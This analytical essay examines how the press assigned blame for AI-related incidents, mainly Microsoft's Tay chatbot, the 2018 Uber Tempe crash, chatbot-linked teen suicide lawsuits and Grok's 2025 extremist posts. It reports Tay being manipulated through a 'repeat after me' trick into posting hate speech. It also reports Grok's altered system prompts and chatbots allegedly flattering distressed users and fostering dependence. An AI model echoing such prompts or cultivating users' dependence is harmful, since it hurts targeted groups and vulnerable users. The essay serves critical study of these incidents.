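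Microsoft gave three explanations in two days. On Thursday morning it told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quoted the statement without that phrase, so *Fortune*'s readers did not see Microsoft pointing to Tay's users. The same day, a spokesperson blamed users more directly in an email, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), that described "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

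On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but he also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

Lee accepted blame for failing to foresee what happened, but not for Tay's design. In a radio commentary that spring, the media scholar David Gunkel complained that Microsoft had first blamed its users and then apologised only for not anticipating the outcome, which still left Tay at fault for the hate speech. Lee's wording supports this criticism, because in his account people attacked, Microsoft overlooked something, and "Tay tweeted". The security vocabulary also suggests a break-in, although users mostly typed requests to a public chatbot.

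Tay came back on March 30, tweeted about drugs and then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second until Microsoft removed it again. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* attributes the return to an accidental release during testing. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues write that Microsoft launched a renewed version, which would be harder to excuse than an accident.

### What users did and what Microsoft built

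In many of the worst tweets, Tay was repeating a slogan that a user had typed after the words "repeat after me." BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who first tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, so the user switched to the repeat game, which worked. Other people gave a picture of Hitler to a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Others noticed and joined in, and word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. This sounds more spontaneous than planned, so "coordinated attack" may be an overstatement, though some users plainly egged each other on.

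The dictated tweets were misuse, but someone at Microsoft had either built the repeat function or left it in.

It is harder to establish whether Tay also *learned* to be offensive. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that it hardly did. He looked through tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, concluded from Tay's behaviour that it used ALICE or a similar library of hand-written conversation rules, and that poor testing had left the repeat rule in place. If they were right, the "AI turns racist" story was wrong, because the part of Tay that failed did not involve learning.

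Tay also produced some offensive tweets that no user had dictated. The Verge and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) both report that when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Trolls may have taught Tay that association, but it could also have come from the material on which Microsoft trained Tay before release. Microsoft described that material only as "public data", a lack of openness that New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticises. Reporters could therefore show that users dictated many tweets and that Tay generated some others without dictation, but they had much less evidence for the popular claim that a day of abuse had changed its character.

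Microsoft was responsible for the missing safeguards. BuzzFeed's sources at the company said Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but these evidently did not stop it from repeating racist terms. Ingram cites Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, who suggested a blacklist of words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. Ingram also recalls that in 2015 Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

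Microsoft had prepared stock answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. The company had therefore already thought about what its chatbot might say in public, so it is hard to accept that nobody there could have foreseen the abuse. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but The Washington Post noted that he did not specify what the "critical oversight" was.

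### What the headlines left out

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* entry collects 28 reports about Tay, most of them from 2016. Five of the headlines describe users corrupting the bot. Only one is plainly critical of the design, "Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design", which the designer Caroline Sinders wrote for her own essay. The collection is not a representative sample, so these proportions are only suggestive.

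In one common pattern, journalists wrote that Tay had turned into something offensive. The *Telegraph* wrote that it "became a Hitler-loving sex robot", and CBS News reported that Microsoft shut it down "after it turned into a Nazi". Nextgov ran *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016). These machine-as-actor accounts leave out both the people who typed the slurs and the people who built a bot that would repeat them. The *Telegraph* and CBS headlines mention Microsoft, but as the company that got rid of the problem.

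Saying that Tay "became a Nazi" also implies that the program had convictions. New America objects that such phrases suggest a more coherent ideology than Tay had, and the tweets support this. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and said "i love feminism now".

Some headlines blamed users. *The Verge* said Twitter had taught the bot, *The Washington Post* said trolls had turned it, and *Wired* told its readers "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk". Users did do much of this, but all three headlines mention Microsoft only as the bot's owner, and *The Verge*'s "taught" assumes that Tay learned, which Ottenheimer disputed. "Twitter" and "your" also extend the blame to millions of people who had never written to Tay.

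MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) presents the company as the actor, and its subheading is about how the outcome could have been avoided. The headline omits the trolls, and a reader could infer that Tay was a neo-Nazi when it was released.

News outlets blamed different parties when covering the same Microsoft apology. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* leads with the company's admission. The BBC's *Tay* says that Microsoft had made it clear Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", and that the episode confirmed how cruel people on the internet can be. Some journalists combined different explanations within a few sentences. The host of WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), an NPR broadcast, first said that humans can make computers run amok, then that Tay "developed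 a mind of her own - sort of".

The headlines are a poor guide to the articles, though. In Ingram's headline, the bot turns into a racist, but his article covers the missing filters and the Coca-Cola precedent. Jezebel used a similar headline, *How Microsoft’s teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare*, but argued that the problem should have been obvious to Microsoft. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), an essay about legal and moral blame, complained that the media had focused overwhelmingly on the users rather than the designers, but conceded that most of the stories it listed stated or implied that Microsoft should have anticipated the failure.

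The account of Tay as an actor in its own right has lasted. Laptop Mag, writing amid concern about the chatbot Grok, called Tay "so evil it had to be erased" in a headline and wrote that it "refused to stay down", although Microsoft had put it back online by mistake. *IA y confianza* (2025), a Spanish-language university teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, has a subtitle that translates as "Tay's betrayal". Even the AI Incident Database lists "Taybot" itself, alongside Microsoft, as a developer and deployer of the system.

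### Counting the culprits

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues gathered 56 stories from 13 news sites. They chose widely read Spanish papers that had published at least two stories devoted to Tay, and added English-language outlets such as *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *Wired*. Three coders sorted the stories by Semetko and Valkenburg's five frames and recorded the responsible actor, the cause, the consequences and the party affected. The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Attribution of responsibility was the main frame in half the stories, conflict appeared in 8, and human interest came third. In almost three-quarters of the stories, journalists tried to identify a culprit.

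| What the coders recorded | Finding | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible actor | Twitter users | 40% |
| | Microsoft | 17% |
| Cause | Orchestrated attack by users | about a third |
| | Interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% |
| | Failure of the machine-learning code | 14% |
| Party most affected | Tay | 33% |
| | Ethnic and religious minorities, and women | 12% |
| | AI in general | 9% |
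| | Twitter users and humans in general | 9% |
| | Microsoft | 5% |

Stories named users as responsible more than twice as often as they named Microsoft. The 14 percent for the software comes from a separate question about causes, so it shouldn't be ranked against the other two figures. For example, a story about trolls who exploited Tay's learning could name users as the actor and the interaction as the cause.

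The figures on victims may be more damning. A third of the stories presented Tay as the victim, sometimes as a "baby robot" harmed by abusers, while about one in eight mentioned the groups its tweets insulted. Readers who pity the bot have a reason to be angry with the trolls, but much less reason to ask what Microsoft owed the people Tay offended.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues call their study exploratory, and some of its details are doubtful. They give the sampling period as April to November 2016, which would exclude the launch, the apology and the second withdrawal, all in March. This may be an error, since they also write that the media reported the failure immediately. No whole number of stories out of 56 gives 40 or 17 percent, so they either rounded loosely or calculated the percentages from fewer stories. If they used all 56, they were comparing about 22 stories with about 10.

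They also don't say whether a coder could record both users and Microsoft as responsible in the same story. If coders had to choose one main culprit, an article that described an attack by trolls and then criticised Microsoft's lack of filters might have counted as blaming only users. That would help explain why 17 percent of stories held Microsoft responsible when the Future of Life Institute found criticism of the company's foresight in most of the stories it looked at. The samples were also different, and the institute didn't count systematically.

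The paper's larger claim, that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events, has some support. Many stories described an orchestrated attack, which was Lee's explanation, and 21 percent repeated remarks about the future of AI that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made at a company conference. But journalists could blame users without Microsoft's help. Before adding the company's first statement to the article at 10:52 on Thursday morning, The Verge's reporter had written that people were feeding Tay abuse. Microsoft probably had more influence on journalists' use of the words "attack" and "coordinated" than on their view that users were at fault.

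### Victim, threat and symbiotic agency

Neff and Nagy studied how people on Twitter explained the same events. They read 1,000 tweets from different users, posted between March 23 and April 6 with hashtags such as #taytweets. After comparing their impressions, they identified two main recurring themes but did not count how often each occurred.

Some people on Twitter saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that reflected the ugly side of humanity. One asked why Microsoft should apologise when the bot had "just held up a mirror". Others saw Tay as a threat and drew on science fiction. "Microsoft created the new Ultron!" wrote one, referring to the murderous robot in an *Avengers* film. The first group attributed nearly all the agency to people, while the second described the technology as out of control. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation fully satisfying.

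Neither theme includes a third view, that Microsoft had designed Tay badly, though people were expressing it on Twitter at the time. Quinn wrote that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people, and the journalist Jeremy Merrill asked whether Microsoft had thought about the problem at all. Those tweets, as Ingram reproduces them, have none of the hashtags that Neff and Nagy searched for, so their sample may have missed some of the people who blamed the company. Neff and Nagy also quote critics of the design in their account of the event.

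Neff and Nagy propose "symbiotic agency", which extends the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency. In proxy agency, people get something done through others because they lack the means or think others will do it better. Neff and Nagy apply this to tools and stress that people and tools influence each other. For example, a user with forty followers could get Tay to post a slur it would not otherwise have posted, and so reach thousands of people the user could not have reached alone, from an account bearing Microsoft's name.

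They argue that the program alone can't explain the failure, mainly because XiaoIce, whose code was functionally similar, had worked well on Chinese social networks. The comparison is suggestive, but New America notes that speech is more restricted in China, and the two bots may have differed in the part of the code that caused the failure. If Thomas was right about the rule left over from an old library, Tay might have failed in much the same way anywhere users discovered that rule.

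### Should only Microsoft answer for Tay?

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues contrast two approaches to assigning responsibility for a bot's behavior. In the "context-dependent" approach, which they say includes symbiotic agency, a bot that learns from its surroundings has no single author, so everyone who interacts with it shares responsibility. The "structuralist" approach, for which their leading example is Johnson's work, holds the people and institutions that design and manage the bot responsible. The context-dependent approach avoids the responsibility gap by making everybody responsible instead of nobody, but in practice someone who wants an apology may notice little difference.

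The paper uses both theories. It argues that everyone involved shares responsibility for Tay's behaviour, including users, designers and the environment, but that only those who developed, designed and introduced the bot must account for it. The theories can be combined because they mostly address different questions, namely how the tweets came about and who has to explain them and prevent a repetition.

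There is a strong case for blaming Microsoft first, because it chose Twitter, wrote or kept the repeat function, decided what to filter and set the release date, and it could change all of these. The Future of Life Institute fairly objects that nobody can program every rule of politeness in advance, and that limiting what a system learns may also stop it learning good things. But Azhar's suggestions were much less ambitious, and Microsoft could have disabled the repeat command without defining good manners. The institute also doubts that a warning not to send racist tweets would have deterred the trolls, which is a reason to expect the designer to provide protection.

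Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues hold that users should account only for their own messages, not for Tay's. This is harder to defend when a user dictated the tweet, because the two messages are then nearly the same. The Washington Post reported that another user had prompted the insult to Quinn. If that user supplied the words, having a machine deliver them is a poor excuse. The user owes Quinn an apology, and Microsoft owes her one for building the bot that delivered the insult, with neither's responsibility reducing the other's. The view that responsibility was dispersed is also right that users contributed to what happened, but it offers no way to distinguish a ringleader from someone who asked Tay for a joke.

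Lee apologised publicly on Microsoft's behalf and promised to fix the vulnerability, but he did not identify it. Reporters could not have found out from his post whether Tay had learned its racism from users, been told what to say, or acquired some of it from its training data.

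## What decides whether a story blames the user or the company?

Reporters covering Tay got most of what they knew about how the bot worked from Microsoft, because nobody outside the company could inspect it. Whether a story blames careless users or a careless company may therefore depend on who speaks to reporters first. Three sets of incidents suggest that the first source often shapes the early stories, but that its account lasts only if nobody better informed contradicts it.

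| Case | Who spoke first | Early headlines | Later evidence | Did coverage change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, March 2018 | Police | A self-driving car killed a pedestrian; then, Uber was probably not at fault | Video of a distracted safety driver; federal findings about Uber | Yes, within days and again over 20 months |
| Sewell Setzer and Character.AI, October 2024 | His mother and her lawyers | Could AI be to blame for a suicide? | Little that a court tested before the settlement | Not much |
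| Adam Raine and OpenAI, August 2025 | His parents and their lawyers | A suicidal teenager confided in ChatGPT | OpenAI's court reply, which alleged misuse | Reporters added the defence but remained critical of the company |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users who saw the posts, then xAI | A chatbot brings up "white genocide" unasked | A changed instruction, according to xAI | Yes, within two days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users who saw the posts, then Elon Musk | A chatbot praises Hitler | xAI's account of its own instructions | Partly |

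### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, employed by Uber as a safety driver to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Some of the first headlines were machine-as-actor accounts, including one from the *New York Times* that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites: "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona, Where Robots Roam".

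Within a day, the police had given reporters a different story. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with or without a human driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, in Phoenix New Times, quotes the *Chronicle*'s headline as saying that an early probe showed "no fault by Uber". Moir then told the *Arizona Republic* that the crash was "unavoidable", and outlets around the world repeated her conclusions. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported them in *Fortune* on the evening after the crash.

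Moir's department had barely started investigating, and she was relying on video from Uber's car and on the safety driver, Vasquez. In The Drive's *Uber May Not Be at Fault in Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident*, Moir relays Vasquez's description of the crash as "like a flash". The first account, which blamed Herzberg, therefore came partly from Vasquez by way of the police.

Kelcie Ralph, of Rutgers University, and her colleagues analysed 200 articles about pedestrian and cyclist deaths in ordinary crashes and concluded that local news "subtly, but consistently" blames the victims. Streetsblog USA (2019) notes in its summary of the study that the surviving driver is often the only witness the police talk to.

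One early mistake made Uber look worse, though. Police said the car was doing 38 miles per hour in a 35 zone, but the posted limit was 45.

The account that blamed Herzberg was challenged within four days. Police released video from inside the car that showed Vasquez looking away from the road, and Streetsblog USA's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) used it to dispute the officers' first statements. Some attention then moved to Vasquez. The *Wall Street Journal* put her prior record in a headline, and Splinter's *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* objected that the record had nothing to do with her ability to operate the car.

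It is less clear how completely the coverage turned against the safety driver. Elish writes that the media "relatively quickly" began to focus on her as the cause, and MIT Technology Review describes headlines that focused on Uber at first and shifted to the distracted driver within days. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) similarly calls a considerable number of the articles "remarkably skewed" towards blaming the human driver. But less than two weeks after the crash, Dawid (2018), in *Scrutiny Turns Toward Uber After First Pedestrian Death by Autonomous Vehicle*, described attention moving toward the company. All four sources give impressions of the coverage rather than counts. Stories focused on the driver and stories focused on Uber were evidently both available by the end of March.

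In June, Tempe's investigators contradicted their chief and called the crash "entirely avoidable". Phone records showed Vasquez had *The Voice* playing on her phone until about the moment the car hit Herzberg, although she had told police she wasn't using the phone. The police asked prosecutors to charge her with manslaughter. Moir told Phoenix New Times that "perhaps I should have worded it differently", and complained that the *Chronicle* had taken her words out of context.

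### What the safety board found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, was slower but gave reporters much more information about Uber. In a preliminary report in May 2018, the board said that Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2018). Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but had not designed the system to alert her. In November 2019 the board published more than 400 pages of documents, and Fortune (2019) reported from them that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

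The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and never correctly predicted her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its normal braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so it relied on Vasquez to respond. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

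The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

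The NTSB's findings on Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash could fairly support several different headlines. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) blamed the company. FenderBender (2019), a magazine for collision repair shops, blamed the driver in its headline, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) named both. All three appeared the day after the board met. Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain whom a headline puts first, because these writers had the same findings at the same time. Three headlines are too few to show how the wider press divided, but they show that an editor's choice can matter as much as the source.

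They also turned a finding about causes into a verdict. The NTSB states in the report that it "does not assign fault or blame", and a federal statute bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in civil damages suits. "Probable cause" describes causal responsibility, so a headline writer who changes it to "blames" adds a moral judgement. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, made that easy, though, by calling the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

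The legal outcome was closer to FenderBender's headline than to Engadget's. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and Newsday (2023) reported that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

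### The moral crumple zone

Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash to illustrate the idea of a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose, and that news coverage helps produce it.

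Elish argues that engineers automate the routine part of a task because they consider the machine more reliable than a person. But they, or their regulators, keep a person on hand in case it fails. People are bad at taking over suddenly, and they get worse as their skills and attention fade from lack of use. When something goes wrong, the operator is the last person who could have prevented it, so investigators and reporters find operator error. Elish observes that "human error" usually refers to the operator, not the system's designers.

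Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on, because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank, and managers had put up with a filter that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish attributes this emphasis partly to press releases that the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator issued before any full investigation.

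She contrasts this with the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose operators largely escaped blame. The press learned of the machine's overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the Therac-25 case also differed in that the operators could not have known the machine had malfunctioned.

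Another of her own cases fits the hypothesis badly. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators completed their report three years later and described a combination of causes. American news outlets still led with the pilots, even though reporters had the full investigation available. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors.

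Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept of the crumple zone, which Elish defines as *mis*attributed responsibility. Uber gave her a job that encourages inattention, had recently removed the second operator from the car, and rarely checked the video of its drivers. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But the board also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and Vasquez chose to stream a television show, so some of the responsibility was hers. The better argument is about how the blame was divided, because prosecutors punished only her for a crash that the board found Uber had contributed to through its design, staffing and supervision.

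Vasquez first gave her side to a journalist in 2022, when Lauren Smiley interviewed her for *Wired*. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* reprints the article with Smiley's notes. Smiley used the NTSB's records to recount the system's changing classifications to the hundredth of a second, and Vasquez's own account to describe the night from the driver's seat. She also described a poster in Uber's garage that warned drivers about their phones with the words "It Can Wait", which counts against placing all the blame on the company. Articles like this show that coverage can change, but in this case the change took four years and a 10,000-word feature.

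### When the first source is a lawsuit

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His death became national news only in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The *New York Times* headline was "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?"

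Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their lawyers quoted at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. The *Times* headline this time was "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In."

In both cases, the public heard first from a plaintiff, which favours an account that blames the company, for reasons largely unrelated to the reporter's opinions. A family cannot sue a chatbot, so its lawyers need a person or a company as the defendant. To win on a claim of defective design or failure to warn, they must also connect the harm to something the company did, so they describe the chatbot's behaviour as the company's choice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed that October. The states cite the flattery and imitation of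 human emotion in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. A reporter might have written that the chatbot flattered people, whereas the lawyers say OpenAI built it that way to keep people talking.

A legal complaint is also easy to report. It has a chronology, named defendants and quotations, and American law generally protects journalists who accurately report its allegations, even if they later prove false. Some lawyers make reporting easier still. In a press release about three new suits against OpenAI, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) linked to the court filings and, under the headline, quoted a parent's objection that OpenAI may talk to children while "I can no longer talk to mine".

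Two stories from June 2026 show how a lawsuit can focus coverage on the company's failures. In its summary of *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, CBS News writes that a mother has sued, "alleging the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide". In the summary of *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, Washenko (2026) describes a parent "claiming its chatbot did not do enough". Both writers correctly present these claims as accusations. But the plaintiff still chose the question, which is what the company failed to do, and the defendant's answer usually comes weeks or months later.

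On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In November 2025 its lawyers filed an answer denying that ChatGPT caused the death. They argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. They cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively.

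This account blamed the user, but it did not displace the Raines' earlier one. The *Guardian*'s headline, "ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology", reported the defence but focused on the company's act of blaming. That may be because the Raines' account came first, or because most readers would find it distasteful for a company to blame a dead 16-year-old, whenever it did so.

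OpenAI's use of "misuse" and a string of near-synonyms is partly routine drafting, because defendants in American civil cases list every defence they might want to use and can lose the ones they leave out. But OpenAI supported the claim of misuse with facts about Raine's conduct, and reporters were right to treat it as a real claim. As a moral argument it is open to question, because breaking the terms of service doesn't make a use unforeseeable, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could expect some of them to be distressed teenagers who ignore the terms. The defence is stronger on causation, which depends on the complete conversations and on what else was happening in Raine's life.

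*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins with these two deaths. In one of its experiments, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the story also included the developer, participants considered the human user less of a cause, but their view of the AI's role did not weaken. If that holds for chatbot deaths, reporting a lawsuit against the company would make readers hold the user less responsible and the AI as responsible as before. The experiment used a fictional theft, though, so applying its result to a suicide is speculative.

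In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also means no jury will decide how much the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The public record will remain mostly what his mother's lawyers alleged and what the companies said in reply.

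The Raines sued in California's state courts, where Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October 2026. Courts have consolidated many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Four more private suits followed on October 14, the same day the eight attorneys general sued. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that are now set to consider many of the same claims, so more than one court will test OpenAI's misuse defence if the company repeats it.

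### Grok and a company's changing explanations

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X, so anyone could see the first evidence of its failures in 2025. Reporters could read Grok's posts themselves instead of relying on a police chief or a lawyer to describe them. They needed sources only to explain why Grok had posted them.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Early headlines described a bot's strange behaviour, such as the *Guardian*'s "Musk's AI Grok bot rants about 'white genocide' in South Africa in unrelated chats". When some users asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, and several news outlets quoted this. The reply was poor evidence, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation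 of its behaviour without access to the real cause, but it turned out to be roughly correct.

The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. This explanation put no blame on users, and it did not quite blame the company either, because "unauthorized" suggests a rogue employee, whom xAI never named. TechCrunch attributed the explanation to xAI in its headline, "xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'".

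Reporters had reason to be sceptical. Musk had often promoted similar claims about South Africa. In February, a senior xAI engineer had also blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Even if one person made the May change without permission, a single person could get around xAI's review process. The company effectively admitted this by promising new checks. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which mattered two months later.

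On July 8, Grok produced posts that praised Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Many headlines had the chatbot as the actor, such as NPR's "Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'". But xAI by then published its prompts, so journalists could look for a cause themselves, and they found a recently added instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if these were well substantiated. As a result, some of the earliest stories included evidence against the company.

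On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Tay in 2016, but it stressed an attack rather than a weakness in the bot. Someone who read only the BBC's headline, "Musk says Grok chatbot was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler", would probably conclude that trolls were mainly at fault.

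Three days later, xAI apologised and said that an update to the code supplying Grok's instructions had been active for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts when a thread contained them.

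xAI's account partly supports Musk's remark, since Grok did follow users' lead. But it did so because xAI had instructed it to, which Musk didn't mention. The historian Angus Johnston disputed even the claim that Grok was echoing users. He pointed out that in one widely shared example, Grok introduced the antisemitism into a thread where nobody had posted anything bigoted, and kept going when users objected. If he is right, xAI's explanation is at best incomplete. No outside investigator with access to the company's logs has publicly settled the question.

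### How much of this has anyone measured?

The dates are the firmest part of the argument. They show that a reporter writing on the first day could not have used what came out later. Tempe's police chief spoke within a day of the crash, and the NTSB adopted its final report after 20 months. OpenAI formally answered the Raines' complaint three months after it was filed, and xAI gave a technical account three days after Musk's remark.

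Companies often blamed the user or a third party in statements that journalists or regulators obtained from them, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The paper covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and looks closely at 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses. About 97 percent of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of an official, proactive response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others contained the company statements. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made many more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers had been able to tailor it to their own practice.

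That finding supports the idea that a story built on a company statement will lean towards blaming users. However, the pattern comes from a collection of English-language news, and Richards and colleagues did not compare stories written before and after a company spoke. Other research on AI incidents offers even less evidence on this question. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found a distinct cluster of self-driving car reports in every period they examined, but they grouped reports by subject and did not code blame. The closest count of blame is Ralph's analysis of 200 stories, which covers ordinary crashes.

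The claim that first-day stories reach more people than corrections do is also an inference. It is plausible because a death or a chatbot praising Hitler is usually bigger news than a revised finding 20 months later. But nobody has published readership figures for the early and late coverage of these cases, and the Tempe findings also got prominent headlines. There is better evidence that a story's wording may influence readers who see only that version. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes an experiment in which small changes to a crash story altered how much people blamed the driver. The experiment doesn't show how many readers of a first story also see a later one.

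The cases differ in other ways that could explain the results just as well. Herzberg was a homeless woman crossing outside a crosswalk, while Setzer and Raine were children whose parents could speak for them. Vasquez was on video. The people who prompted Grok were mostly anonymous, and its owner was one of the most famous men in the world. If reporters find it easier to blame someone visible and harder to blame a sympathetic victim, the headlines might have been the same regardless of which source spoke first. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many incidents in which similar people suffered similar harms but different sources spoke first.

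The order in which accounts appear matters least when reporters can check the first one themselves. Video of the Tempe crash weakened the police account within days, and in July 2025 journalists could compare Musk's explanation with the prompts xAI had published. Reporters have no equivalent evidence when a death is linked to a chatbot, because the conversations are private and no American body investigates such cases as the NTSB investigates crashes. Lawyers can force a company to hand over records during a lawsuit, but a settlement usually ends that process before the public sees most of them.

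## How did "AI goes rogue" become a common story in 2025 and 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, stories about AI "going rogue" were common enough for journalists to complain about them. Anika Collier Navaroli wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) that she had lost count of them. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas told insurance industry readers that the year's headlines had been "awash with tales of rogue AI agents". Both were giving impressions, since nobody seems to have published a count.

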